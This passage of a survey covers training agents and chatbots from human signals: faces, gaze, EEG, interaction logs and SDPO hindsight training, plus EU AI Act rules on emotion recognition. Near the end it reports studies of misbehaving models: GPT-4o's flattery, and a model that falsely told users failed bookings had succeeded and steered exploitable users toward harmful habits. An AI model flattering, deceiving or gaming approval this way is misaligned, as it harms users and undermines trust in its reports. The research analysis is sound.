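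A reward model could also learn to recognise smooth, purposeful movement without using the instruction. To discourage this, the team created an artificial failure for about a third of the episodes by swapping in an instruction or an answer from another episode. Swapping the instruction leaves the movements unchanged, so the model has to compare them with the instruction to detect the failure.

### Training against replayed people

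Reinforcement learning needs far more practice than people can provide live, so the DeepMind team reused its recordings. For each practice episode, the team rebuilt the original room and played back everything the human setter had said and done, while the agent acted freely.

A person in a recording cannot react to the agent. If the agent asks which cup the setter means, it gets no answer, and if it works more slowly than the solver in the recording, the next instruction may arrive too early. This kind of practice can't teach the agent to hold a conversation and, like other training on logged data, it covers only the requests that people happened to make. The agent also continued to imitate human players during this stage.

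Even so, the trained agent succeeded in 89% of live interactions with people. The paper gives this as 92% of the human success rate in some places and 93% in others, which puts the rate for people in the same role at about 96% or 97%. On 162 situations taken from episodes in which setters had tried to challenge the agent, the trained agent also beat an imitation-only agent with more than twice as many parameters.

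Rewards from a program worked less well. The team trained another agent with automatic checks on six simple tasks, such as placing one object next to another. It did well on those tasks but poorly on people's varied requests.

As the agent improves, its behaviour moves away from what raters have marked, so developers need new marks. The team tried this with one task, building towers. It collected 55,000 episodes with the original agent, trained a better one, collected another 66,000 with that one and trained again. By the second round, the agent scored higher than people on tests of tower building.

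The marks helped more with movement than with answering questions. The team warns that they could also make agents short-sighted by favouring visible short-term progress. If the agent has to move the cup out of the way before it can complete the task, raters may mark that step as a mistake, and the agent may learn to avoid it.

### Dividing one rating with the help of a face

Marks also take a lot of work, because someone has to watch every episode. *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) introduces GELI, a method that uses one rating per conversation and takes the remaining evidence from the listener's face.

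Their data came from 1,656 video conversations between people, 850 hours in total. After each call, participants said how positive or negative they had felt during it. GELI trains a reward model to give a score r to each utterance, using two losses. The first requires the scores to add up to the listener's rating R:

rating loss = ( R − sum of all r )²

The second compares each score with the listener's reaction:

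face loss = average of ( f − r )²

Here f is 1 if an emotion classifier detects a positive expression on the listener's face, and 0 otherwise. The full loss is a weighted sum of the two.

Suppose one person makes four remarks, the other smiles after the first and third, and the final rating is 2. A score of 0.5 for every remark brings the rating loss to zero, but so do many other ways of dividing the 2 among the remarks. The face loss for equal scores is 0.25, whereas scores of 1, 0, 1 and 0 bring both losses to zero. If the rating were 3, no set of scores could bring both losses to zero, and the result would depend on how the two losses are weighted.

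The reward model takes only text as input, so it has to learn which words tend to please a listener. Developers therefore don't need a camera when they use it to train a chatbot.

This table compares reward models trained with either signal and with both. The last column shows how much higher the model scores remarks that were followed by a positive expression:

| Training signal | Squared error on the final rating | Score difference for positive expressions |
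|---|---|---|
| None, always predicts the average rating | 245.5 | 0 |
| Rating only | 172.2 | 0.007 |
| Face only | 1,546.2 | 0.256 |
| Rating and face (GELI) | 176.9 | 0.063 |

When trained on the rating alone, the model gave nearly the same score to every remark, so the scores did little to show which remarks mattered. Training on the face alone produced more varied scores, but they didn't add up to the rating, partly because that loss doesn't tie them to the rating scale. GELI combined most of the accuracy of the rating-only model with some of the variation of the face-only model. Its typical error in predicting ratings, the square root of the figure in the table, was 13.3 points, a modest improvement on the 15.7 from always predicting the average.

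The team then used each reward model to train LLaMA-2, a language model from Meta, with PPO. Crowd workers read part of a conversation and several possible replies, and picked all the replies that met each criterion:

| Source of the reply | Positive | Interesting | Would talk to again | Sensible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in the original call | 16.3% | 17.3% | 17.3% | 85.3% |
| LLaMA-2 before training | 26.7% | 24.3% | 28.0% | 80.3% |
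| Trained on rating only | 16.3% | 18.0% | 11.3% | 69.0% |
| Trained on face only | 25.3% | 19.3% | 26.0% | 90.0% |
| Trained with GELI | 44.3% | 38.0% | 41.7% | 80.7% |

GELI did best on six of the study's eight criteria. Training on the rating alone made LLaMA-2 worse on all eight, and training on the face alone had mixed results. The workers preferred LLaMA-2's original replies to what people had actually said. Real speech is full of remarks like "uh huh", which can work well in a call but read poorly on a page, so these results may not carry over to live conversation.

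Lee, Park and colleagues trained each model only once, so chance could have affected their results. A later test of GELI with the same base model and conversation data found smaller gains. The share of replies from a chatbot that workers would talk to again rose from 16.3% to 23.3%, and the share they found positive rose only from 22.0% to 25.7%. The workers in that test had more kinds of reply to choose from, which may have lowered all the percentages.

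#### Using a language model to divide the rating

That later test appears in *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025), which replaces GELI's fixed rule for faces with a language model's judgement. OpenAI's o3-mini reads the whole transcript and the final rating, then divides the rating among one speaker's remarks. In a second version, o3-mini also reads a description of the listener's reaction to each remark, including pitch, loudness, gaze, nods, smiles and the estimated strength of eight facial expressions, such as happiness and contempt. A small text-only reward model learns to reproduce the scores.

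In one call, a speaker asked whether the other person had finished college. Given only the words, o3-mini treated the question as neutral or slightly positive because it showed interest. When o3-mini was also given the listener's reactions, it scored the question clearly negative. A transcript can't show that kind of discomfort in a listener, though o3-mini still had to guess that the question had caused it.

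Overall, the reactions added little on this data. Workers would talk to the chatbot again for 20.0% of replies without reactions and 21.3% with them, while the share of positive replies fell from 25.3% to 23.3%. Reactions made more difference on a set of emotional-support conversations, where the share of replies for which workers would talk to the chatbot again rose from 31.1% to 39.9%. These results also come from single training runs.

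### Where people look

An eye tracker records which words or parts of a picture someone looks at, and for how long. Unlike a preference label, this could show which part of a response a rater was thinking about.

Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Eye to AI*, added predicted gaze, rather than recorded gaze, to reward models for text. A model trained on earlier reading studies predicted how long people would look at each word, and the reward model received these predictions, converted into embeddings, along with the text. With the best settings, a reward model based on Llama 3 improved from 65.9% to 70.2% accuracy on one preference data set and from 54.7% to 62.3% on another. These gains are 4.3 and 7.6 percentage points, or about 18 and 28 more correct pairs on small test sets. The paper's introduction reports gains of over 10%, but these are relative. The team didn't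 use the reward models to train a policy.

It is unclear why this works. The predicted gaze is computed from the response text, so it can't contain information about what a particular rater thought. It may point the reward model to useful features of the wording, such as long or rare words, which the model would otherwise have to learn from only about 6,000 training pairs.

Recorded gaze contains some information about preferences. For *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), 24 people read and judged responses from the first of these two data sets. They spent slightly longer per word on responses that the data set marked as rejected. If the differences in reading time follow a bell curve, choosing the response that people read faster would match the label in only about 58% of pairs. Predicted gaze showed an even smaller difference in total reading time, and the difference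 was not statistically significant on responses with unanimous annotations. The benefit of predicted gaze in reward models therefore probably doesn't come from reproducing how people read responses they dislike.

The relationship was reversed for images in *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026), which recorded the gaze of 30 people as they made 1,800 choices between generated images. People looked longer at the image they went on to choose, for an average of 2.30 seconds compared with 2.13 for the other. A reward based on gaze would therefore need to treat a long look differently for text and for images.

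Gaze predicted which image people chose with 68% accuracy, excluding where they looked last. This prediction has limited value if people press a button to record their choice. Gaze may be more useful for estimating how confident they are. The number of times people switched their gaze between the images separated confident choices from less confident ones with 66% accuracy, compared with 55% for always guessing the more common answer. Developers could give uncertain choices less weight in training, though they could also ask raters how confident they are, as this study did.

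#### Newer uses of gaze

Readers take in more than the word they are looking at. In English they can pick up information from about 3 or 4 letters to the left and 14 or 15 to the right. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, therefore spread each word's predicted reading time over its neighbours:

weight = e^( −distance² / (2 × width²) )

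The reward model learns separate widths for the left and right of the central token. In one setup, the widths averaged 0.80 tokens on the left and 3.47 on the right. With these widths, a token two places to the right would get 85% of the central token's weight before rescaling, while a token two places to the left would get 4%.

Spreading the reading times raised accuracy from 68.4% to 74.7% in one setup and from 69.2% to 74.8% in another. The gain was less than two points when the team added the gaze embeddings to the text embeddings instead of placing them alongside. These figures are averages over six runs, but in the two setups with large gains, results without spreading varied a lot from run to run. The learned spreading widths also varied, and in one setup the left and right widths were nearly equal. Part of the improvement may therefore come from smoothing noisy predictions rather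 than from imitating human attention.

Gaze can also help assign credit within a response. Galliamov, Titov and Pershin (2025), in *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling*, used predicted gaze to divide one reward among the tokens of a response. Training converged faster, and performance was the same or slightly better.

Recorded gaze on an image seems more promising, since it can show which details people needed to answer a question. In *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026), a vision-language model first learns to imitate reasoning built around the places where people looked. It is then trained with reinforcement learning without gaze, with 95% of the reward given for a correct answer. This second stage should make the model less likely to keep habits from human gaze that lead to wrong answers.

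### Brain signals

When someone notices a mistake, their brain produces a characteristic electrical response that can be measured with EEG, which uses electrodes on the scalp. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) explains that this response is attractive as a reward because it is involuntary and doesn't interrupt the task. However, many systems need calibration for each user. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) reports that a robot arm was faster at learning to reach around obstacles when its reward included these signals. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025), a more preliminary study, uses a different technique, fNIRS, to match brain signals to how well an agent is performing.

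Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, recorded EEG from ten people while they judged whether generated images fitted a prompt. The best classifier separated satisfied from unsatisfied reactions with 80.7% accuracy. It used signals from before the person pressed the button, to avoid detecting the hand movement instead of the judgement. The team excluded trials in which people changed their rating on a second look, so this figure applies only to clear opinions.

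When the system detects dissatisfaction, another model rewrites the prompt and the image generator tries again. The system doesn't train the generator. With GPT-4o's image generator, the share of satisfying results rose from 64.8% for the first image to 92.4%. Extra attempts can explain much of this. If every attempt independently had a 64.8% chance of success, at least one of two attempts would succeed 88% of the time, and at least one of three 96%. The system still needs the brain signal to decide when to stop, but anyone who can press a button could do that more reliably. The system is meant mainly for people who have difficulty speaking or moving, though all ten participants were healthy.

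### Does a pleased face mean a good answer?

GELI's face loss treats a remark as good if the listener looks pleased. To test this, the team asked people to read remarks from the calls and judge whether each one would make the listener feel positive. Remarks that had been followed by a positive expression scored 0.087 higher on average, a real but small difference. The result shows that faces partly reflect how pleasant a remark is, but not that pleasant remarks are accurate or useful.

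The clearest problem arises when the correct answer is bad news. Suppose someone shows an assistant a poisonous mushroom and asks whether it is safe to eat. The correct "no" may bring a disappointed look and a score of 0, while a dangerous "yes" brings a smile and a score of 1. The harm comes after the recording ends, so the score doesn't reflect it. The final rating doesn't reflect it either, because it measures how the person felt during the conversation.

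*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* contains some evidence of this trade-off. On the emotional-support conversations, training with the rating and the listener's reactions raised the share of replies that workers found positive from 17.0% to 36.0%. The share they found sensible fell from 92.0% to 77.0%, compared with a fall to 83.0% when training used only the rating and transcript. A developer who measured only how positive the replies were would have missed this drop. Sensible replies didn't become rarer on the other two data sets, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

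Smiles can also mislead, because people smile politely at boring stories and awkward questions, especially when the other person can see them. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) cites psychological research suggesting that people may express negative emotions more readily to artificial agents. A reward model trained on calls between people could therefore misjudge what users want from an assistant. The study labels responses more safely by asking users whether the last one had dissatisfied them.

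Expressions also differ between people. Customs about when to smile vary between cultures, and Parkinson's disease or facial paralysis can make a satisfied person look indifferent. Autistic people may express pleasure in ways that a classifier trained mostly on others doesn't recognise. GELI scores every expression that isn't positive as 0, so someone whose face moves little seems to dislike almost everything. If one user smiles after 40% of good answers and another after 5%, the face loss will mostly teach the model what pleases the first user. Calibrating the classifier for each person might help, but would require more recordings of each person's face.

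Even a sincere reaction may be to something other than what was just said. A listener on a video call, for example, may be smiling at a cat in the room. *From Punchlines to Predictions* (2025) uses laughter in recordings of stand-up comedy to label jokes. It labels the sentence just before the laugh as the funny one, but acknowledges that this may be wrong.

During reinforcement learning, a policy can exploit these weaknesses. *Comedic Fool's Gold* (2026) describes a chatbot rewarded for the laughter that another model predicts from its audience. Adding laughter to the chatbot's own reply raised the prediction, so the researchers removed that laughter before scoring. Earlier laughter from the other person also raised the prediction, even though the chatbot's latest reply had not caused it. Comparing possible replies to the same conversation can reduce this second problem, because the earlier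 mood is the same for all of them. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) does this with a simulated user, scoring the user's emotion after each possible reply as +1, 0 or −1. This method still rewards the most pleasing reply, whether or not it is true.

It is safer to use reactions to find where something happened than to judge whether it was good. A rater could check the moment in the recording when a user frowned, then mark a mistake or confirm that the answer was right but unwelcome. This would take far less time than having someone watch everything, though it would miss mistakes that users didn't notice.

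### What EU law allows

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data includes physical, physiological and behavioural characteristics, so the definition covers faces and voices, and probably gaze and brain signals, but not the wording of a typed complaint. The Act's introductory text lists satisfaction and amusement as emotions but excludes physical states such as pain and tiredness. It also excludes detecting an obvious smile, frown or raised voice unless the system uses it to infer an emotion, so using a smile as a sign of satisfaction would count.

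Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. An AI office assistant or a school's tutoring software therefore generally can't use people's faces or voices to infer whether they liked an answer. The ban could also cover an employer that uses software to infer from paid raters' faces how they feel about the responses they are judging.

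Outside these settings, emotion recognition can be legal, but Annex III lists it as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems must, among other things, manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Article 50 requires organisations that use emotion recognition to tell the people exposed to it, with an exception for some law enforcement. EU data protection law also applies, so telling people about the system doesn't by itself make the recording lawful.

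Article 2 exempts systems that developers build and use solely for scientific research. It also exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. A laboratory experiment like GELI could qualify, but a product that kept learning from its customers' expressions would not. The classifier that labelled the faces in GELI's training data would count as an emotion recognition system, but a chatbot trained with GELI's reward model probably would not, because it works only with text.

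## Learning from long interaction histories

A preference pair records one choice between two responses. An interaction history also contains what the person did before and after each response, sometimes over months. Suppose someone fixes a leaking tap with the help of an assistant that can see and hear. The history might include:

- a follow-up question about which way to turn a valve;
- a correction, such as "no, the one on the left";
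- a retry, in which the person asks again in almost the same words;
- a closer photo of the same valve;
- an interruption while the assistant is talking;
- a change on a shared screen, as when the person closes a diagram that the assistant opened;
- a message the next morning that the tap still drips.

The last message shows whether the advice worked, which an immediate rating can't show. But a training algorithm would have to connect that message to one piece of advice among dozens from the day before.

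Many of these signals are ambiguous. Users may interrupt to have the assistant repeat something, add detail or change the subject, or to correct a mistake, as Dong and colleagues describe in their benchmark. *SpokenUS* (2026), which describes a simulated user for spoken dialogue, adds that people interrupt when they have heard enough, and cites an estimate that users interrupt up to 25% of responses. Training that treated every interruption as a complaint would penalise some good answers. Retries can be just as unhelpful. In an example from *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), a user repeats a request and adds only the word "Best", which suggests that the user was disappointed but doesn't show what was wrong.

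Histories are also long. Moshi processes 12.5 steps a second and uses eight audio tokens per step for each speaker, so an hour of one speaker takes 12.5 × 8 × 3,600 = 360,000 tokens. Moshi's own audio and text bring the total to 765,000. Qwen3.5-Omni's encoder reduces an hour of sound to 22,500 tokens, but a year of weekly one-hour conversations would still be more than four times the length of that model's context window. A transcript is shorter, but it leaves out the tone of voice, the photos and what was on the screen.

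### How often people give feedback without being asked

The best evidence comes from text chats. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, examined 223 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats, and found feedback in 77 of them. The 101 instances of feedback included 37 repeated or rephrased requests, 31 complaints, 24 requests for clarification and only nine positive remarks. Users have a practical reason to correct a chatbot, because they may get a better answer, but no such reason to thank it.

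This feedback is hard to detect automatically. A language model marked 134 passages in the same conversations. Of these, 58 matched the researchers' annotations and 76 did not, though the researchers consider many of the 76 debatable. The model also missed about 40% of the passages the researchers had annotated.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, annotated every user turn after the first in 109 conversations and found feedback in more than half of those turns. Most of the conversations came from a set in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback, which inflates the rate. But feedback was even more common in 34 random conversations from WildChat, a collection of everyday chats.

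Frequent feedback isn't necessarily useful for training. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite responses that users had complained about, once with the complaint in the prompt and once without. They then fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on each set of rewrites, using chats from two sources. Including the complaint raised three of four scores on MT-Bench, which has short questions, but lowered all four by 4 to 20 points on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests. The researchers suggest that training a model to infer unspoken wishes may make it follow clear instructions less closely.

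One message can also mix different kinds of feedback. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, had an 8-billion-parameter model split real users' messages into separate points and sort them. It classed 19% of the points as necessary for any correct response, such as a factual correction, and 43% as refinements that suited the occasion, such as a request for a kitchen analogy. The other 38% contained nothing reliable to learn.

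Simulated users gave feedback that was relevant, specific and clear enough to act on in 97.0% of tasks, while real users did so in only 50.4%, according to an AI annotator. Experiments with simulated users therefore probably overstate how well a method will work after release.

### Training on the user's next message

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train on raw conversations without labels or a reward model. They rely on the fact that a model can often tell what was wrong with its answer once it has the user's reply. Their method is a form of self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), in which the model acts as its own teacher:

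1. Take the conversation so far, the model's response and the user's next message.
2. Compute the probability of each token in the response in the usual way.
3. Compute these probabilities again with the user's next message in the prompt, along with an instruction to use it as a guide. The team calls this version of the model the hindsight policy.
4. Make a token more likely if its probability rose in step 3, and less likely if it fell.

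The advantage of each token is:

advantage = log( probability with the next message / probability without it )

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and requests only YES or NO. The model writes "YES, water is wet", and the user replies "I said YES or NO only." Suppose the comma after "YES" had a probability of 70% at first and 2% in hindsight. Its advantage is log(0.02/0.70), or −3.6. If the probability of "YES" rises from 90% to 95%, its advantage is +0.05. Training then discourages the extra words and has little effect on the answer, whereas GRPO would give every token the same advantage.

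The full objective compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, not just those of the token in the response:

loss = sum over positions of KL( policy without the next message, hindsight policy )

The hindsight policy stays fixed during each update, so the policy moves towards it and learns to behave as if it had already seen the user's reply. In practice, the team used the simpler token advantages. They also show that SDPO maximises the user's unstated reward under idealised assumptions. One is that people choose each message according to how much it benefits them, which would not hold for a user who politely thanks the model for a bad answer.

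The main training data came from WildFeedback, a selection of WildChat conversations that contain signs of feedback. The team used 14,000 conversations, which gave about 50,000 responses with a next message, and kept at most five earlier messages as context. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the responses, so the trained models learned from reactions to other models' mistakes. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, including a run on randomly chosen WildChat conversations:

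| Test | Before | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3% | 51.9% | 50.7% |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 83.9% | 85.0% | 84.5% |
| Arena-Hard v2 (mathematics and coding) | 14.0% | 15.5% | 13.4% |
| Arena-Hard v2 (creative writing) | 13.7% | 16.2% | 14.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 62.5% | 63.3% | 62.4% |

Most of these gains are small. On IFEval, the improvement from selected conversations is about six of 541 prompts. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on mathematics and coding. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged responses cut its AlpacaEval score from 37.9% to 18.9%, so the improvement didn't come from copying them.

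Irrelevant replies seem to do little harm. In the paper's examples, when the user changed the subject, the advantages stayed close to zero.

### What would change for audio and video

The formula would also work if the conversation contained images or sound, but the training procedure would need several changes.

The hindsight policy would have to understand the reply as the user gave it. For a tired "no, no, the sauce", it would need to process the recording, which helps only if the model can interpret the voice. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that their method works best when the model can already use a user's reply well. Many models interpret tone of voice poorly, so a complaint about tone might produce almost no signal.

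In full-duplex speech, the user may start to object halfway through a response. Only what the assistant said before that moment can have caused the objection, so developers would have to align the two audio streams and exclude later tokens. They would also have to choose which of the assistant's tokens to train on. In Wu and colleagues' experiments with Moshi, including audio tokens in the preference loss eliminated the gains, so text tokens may be the better place to start.

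Re-sent photos create a subtler problem. Suppose a traveller's first photo of a timetable is too blurred to read, the assistant guesses 22:10, and the traveller sends a sharper photo that shows 22:40. If the hindsight policy receives the sharper photo, it will give "22:40" a high probability. The loss then pulls the policy towards answering "22:40" from the blurred photo, when it should have learned to ask for a better one. Developers could test this by training one model with the second photo in the hindsight prompt and another with only the user's words, then counting how often each model states a time when given an unreadable photo.

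Finally, the hindsight policy has to process the whole context a second time, which takes little compute for five text messages but a lot for several minutes of video.

### Learning from speech and image logs

Voice assistants learned from their logs long before chatbots did. Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues used three months of anonymised logs from Amazon's Alexa in *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (2019). When Alexa misheard a request as "play maj and dragons", some users repeated it until Alexa understood "play imagine dragons". The system pools such sequences across millions of customers and estimates which rewording is most likely to succeed. If a misheard request succeeds 5% of the time, and 25% of users move on to a particular rewording that succeeds 90% of the time, the rewording scores 0.25 × 0.90, or 22.5%. This is higher than 5%, so Alexa starts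 to substitute the rewording automatically.

In live tests, this reduced the rate of failed requests by more than 30%. However, the system learned only from transcripts, and it changed the user's request instead of training a model to respond better.

In *What to Edit Next*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined 100,000 pairs of successive requests from logs of Alibaba's Qwen App, where people edit images through conversation. They found that 80.1% of the follow-ups depended on the picture, so most would be hard to interpret from a text log.

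The team trained a model to suggest further edits, using clicks on earlier suggestions as feedback. The reward model learned from 164,401 pairs of clicked and unclicked suggestions. Training on clicks and several text-based rewards raised the share of suggestions that didn't fit the image, such as changing an object that wasn't there, from 3.0% to 3.7%. Users can find a suggestion appealing enough to click even when the edit is impossible. When the team added a reward from a model that checked each suggestion against the image, the share fell to 0.9%.

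In a live test with millions of users, people clicked on suggestions 32.7% more often than with the previous system. That comparison covers the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the clicks contributed.

Some multimodal histories are synthetic. *InterMT* (2025) contains preferences over conversations with images and text, but AI agents wrote the follow-up questions, so these questions can't show how real users respond to mistakes.

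### Only the response shown gets a reaction

A chat log usually contains one response to each request. If the user complains, the log doesn't show whether another response would have done better.

Click logs have a similar gap. The Qwen App shows three suggestions at a time, and users may click one without looking at those below it. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare a clicked suggestion only with unclicked ones above it. They note that this reduces position bias but doesn't remove it, and suggestions that the app never showed receive no feedback.

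If developers know how often the system shows each kind of response, they can correct for it:

weight of a reaction = 1 / probability of showing that response

If an assistant gives a short answer 80% of the time and a detailed one 20% of the time, each reaction to a short answer gets a weight of 1.25 and each reaction to a detailed one gets 5. The correction fails for responses the system never gives. To test the correction, developers could randomise the responses to a small share of requests, use the log to predict which of several policies users will prefer, then check the prediction by running those policies live.

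### People who don't react

Ponnusamy and colleagues note that some users repeat a misheard request more clearly, while others give up or ask for something else. Their system counts a session as successful unless it detects a failure, such as the user saying "stop", so a session in which someone puts up with the wrong song counts as successful.

Users' text reveals only part of this hidden dissatisfaction. In the data for *Beyond Fluent Responses*, users reported being dissatisfied in 17.8% of cases, so random guessing would give an average precision of the same value. Models that used the text beat that by up to 15 points, which is still far from reliable.

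It is unclear whether users who stay silent want different things from users who complain. Developers could ask a random sample of users, including those who never normally react, to rate randomly chosen responses. If silent users preferred a model trained on these ratings to one trained on spontaneous reactions, the usual logs would be biased enough to make models worse for those users.

### When the model changes what people do

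Once a system has learned from its users, their next reactions depend on what it learned. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (2022), also from Amazon, describes this problem in Alexa. After Alexa starts rewriting a request, later feedback is about the rewritten version, and a system that ignores this makes more errors over time. Accounting for this reduced failures by up to 31% in relative terms.

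Repeated updates can also make small errors grow. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied an agent with 600 million parameters that shopped for simulated users and learned every night from the attempts it judged successful, based partly on what the user said. In year-long runs, its average score rose from about 15 to 52 out of 100 in the first week, fell back to 15 by day 14 and ended the year at 5. An agent that instead learned from the true outcomes stayed between 55 and 64 after the first two weeks. The simulated users didn't adapt their behaviour to the agent, so the experiment shows only the effects of the agent's own errors.

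Real users also adapt. They may learn to speak in short commands or stop asking for things that once failed. To measure this, a developer could keep a random group of users on an unchanged model for several months, then compare their requests and ratings with those of users on the updated model.

### Approval of the wrong answers

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training had included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. An earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on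 short-term feedback.

Offline tests looked good before the release, and the users in a small live trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. A live trial that measures approval can't detect flattery, because the model has learned to win approval.

The case doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings, since the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Training otherwise identical models with and without the ratings would isolate their effect. Developers could ask both models about topics on which users hold false beliefs, and contact users a week later to find out whether the models' advice had worked.

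*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports more extreme behaviour in a controlled experiment that trained an 8-billion-parameter model on approval from simulated users. The model learned to claim that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, because the user couldn't see the error. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage harmful habits in users who would approve, even when they were only 2% of users, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

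Filtering the training data with an AI judge helped somewhat but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The team designed some of these users to be easy to exploit, so the experiment doesn't show how common such people are. A model that also received audio of a user's voice or images of their home would have more clues about whom to target.

Users' politeness can harm an agent's learning even without any flattery. In another of Kongsilp's experiments, a separate model classified users' reactions and selected which attempts the agent would learn from. It misclassified warm thanks after failed purchases as approval. After learning from one to three such reactions on the first night, three of five agents almost stopped buying anything. A stricter classifier, which first checked whether a reaction was a clear verdict, kept four of five agents close to the best possible score for two weeks.

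However, even a model that reads users' reactions perfectly can't learn from them what the users don't know. In a customer service test, the simulated customers couldn't see whether the agent had completed their task, and 80% of the attempts the agent learned from were failures for which the customer had thanked it.

Training on praise from real users can reinforce unsafe behaviour. Liu and colleagues found that users praised some responses that broke safety rules at their request. Training on the user's next message carries the same risk. If a user insists that a poisonous mushroom is edible, the hindsight policy may also call it edible, and training would then make the correct warning less likely. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't by itself distinguish harmless feedback from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

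### Preferences that differ between people and change

Developers can adapt a model to one person at a time instead of pooling feedback from people with different tastes. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested this with SDPO, using a simulated user who liked short, casual answers for beginners. After 50 interactions, an AI judge with the same preferences favoured the adapted model over the original more than 85% of the time. When the team reversed the user's preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted to the new ones.

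These simulated users commented only on their preferences, which makes learning far easier than with real people. The same AI model played both the user and the judge.

Images offer another way to infer taste. *ImageGem* (2025) groups each person's generated pictures by similarity and treats a representative group as that person's preference. But people also generate pictures for others, and some pictures turn out badly.

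A test with real users would need to last for months. Each month, participants could compare answers from a general model, a model adapted to them and a model adapted to someone else, without knowing which was which. If people liked both adapted models equally, the training would have improved the answers in general without personalising them.

### Bystanders in the recording

A typed chat contains what the user chose to write, while a recording can also capture a letter on the table or a child in the next room who hasn't agreed to be recorded, even if the user has.

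Researchers now build tests around this kind of background information. *CUE-Mem* (2026) tests whether an assistant can remember preferences that appear only at the edge of a picture or in background noise. *Personal Visual Memory from Explicit and Implicit Evidence* (2026) requires the assistant to combine a detail in an image with text to work out a fact about the user or another person. An assistant that does well on such tests can also learn about people who never spoke to it.

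Wu and colleagues deleted the users' audio and recreated it with a synthetic voice. This removes a bystander's voice, but the bystander's words remain if the transcript includes them. Similarly, blurring faces leaves a letter in the same image readable. To measure how much information leaks, researchers could have consenting actors mention invented facts in the background of recordings, train models on the original and cleaned versions, and then try to extract those facts. They should also check how much less useful the cleaned recordings are for training.

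### Memory or training

A developer can also store the history outside the model and retrieve relevant parts when the user returns. The model's weights then stay the same. Li and colleagues compared this approach with training. A simulated user gave feedback on a set of tasks, and the team tested each method on new requests:

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Ministral 3, 14B |
|---|---|---|
| No use of the history | 49.2 | 49.8 |
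| Retrieving past sessions by keyword | 49.0 | 49.6 |
| Best of four memory systems | 47.5 | 48.1 |
| Fine-tuning on better responses | 48.6 | 49.3 |
| SDPO | 49.6 | 48.7 |
| SLIFT, the team's own method | 55.9 | 53.2 |

Neither retrieval nor the memory systems improved the average score. SDPO did little better, so Kleine Buening and colleagues' gains may not carry over well to other data.

SLIFT trains two small sets of extra weights. The first learns only what any correct response would need. The second examines a draft answer and determines whether to add an optional refinement. Training the first set on optional refinements as well lowered the larger model's score by about two points, so it matters how widely the model applies each lesson.

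The comparison put memory at a disadvantage because the test requests were new tasks, for which old sessions may contain nothing useful. Memory should do better at recalling facts about a particular user, such as a nut allergy or a left-handed tap. Memory also makes deletion simpler, because a developer can erase a stored photo but can't easily remove its influence from a trained model.

Trained skills can also fade. The four agents that did well in Kongsilp's experiment scored 53 to 60 on day 14 but only 9 to 22 by day 60, although they had learned from few mistakes. They had also received few lessons, which may not have been enough to maintain the skill.

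Memory also has weaknesses. OpenAI found that it sometimes made GPT-4o's flattery worse. Systems that save only text summaries lose the background details that *CUE-Mem* tests. Feedback can also be unreliable, whether a system stores it or trains on it. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with fixed weights receives either a success-or-failure verdict after each task or, if it fails, the full correct sequence of actions. The benchmark supplies this feedback without errors, so the experiment doesn't measure how well memory works with feedback from real users.

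A fairer comparison would use the same recordings from real users for every method. One version of the assistant would store transcripts, another would store selected audio and images, a third would train on the recordings, and a fourth would combine memory with training. Researchers could test each version on facts about the user, new tasks and changed preferences. They could also ask each version to forget one recording and check whether any of its content remained.
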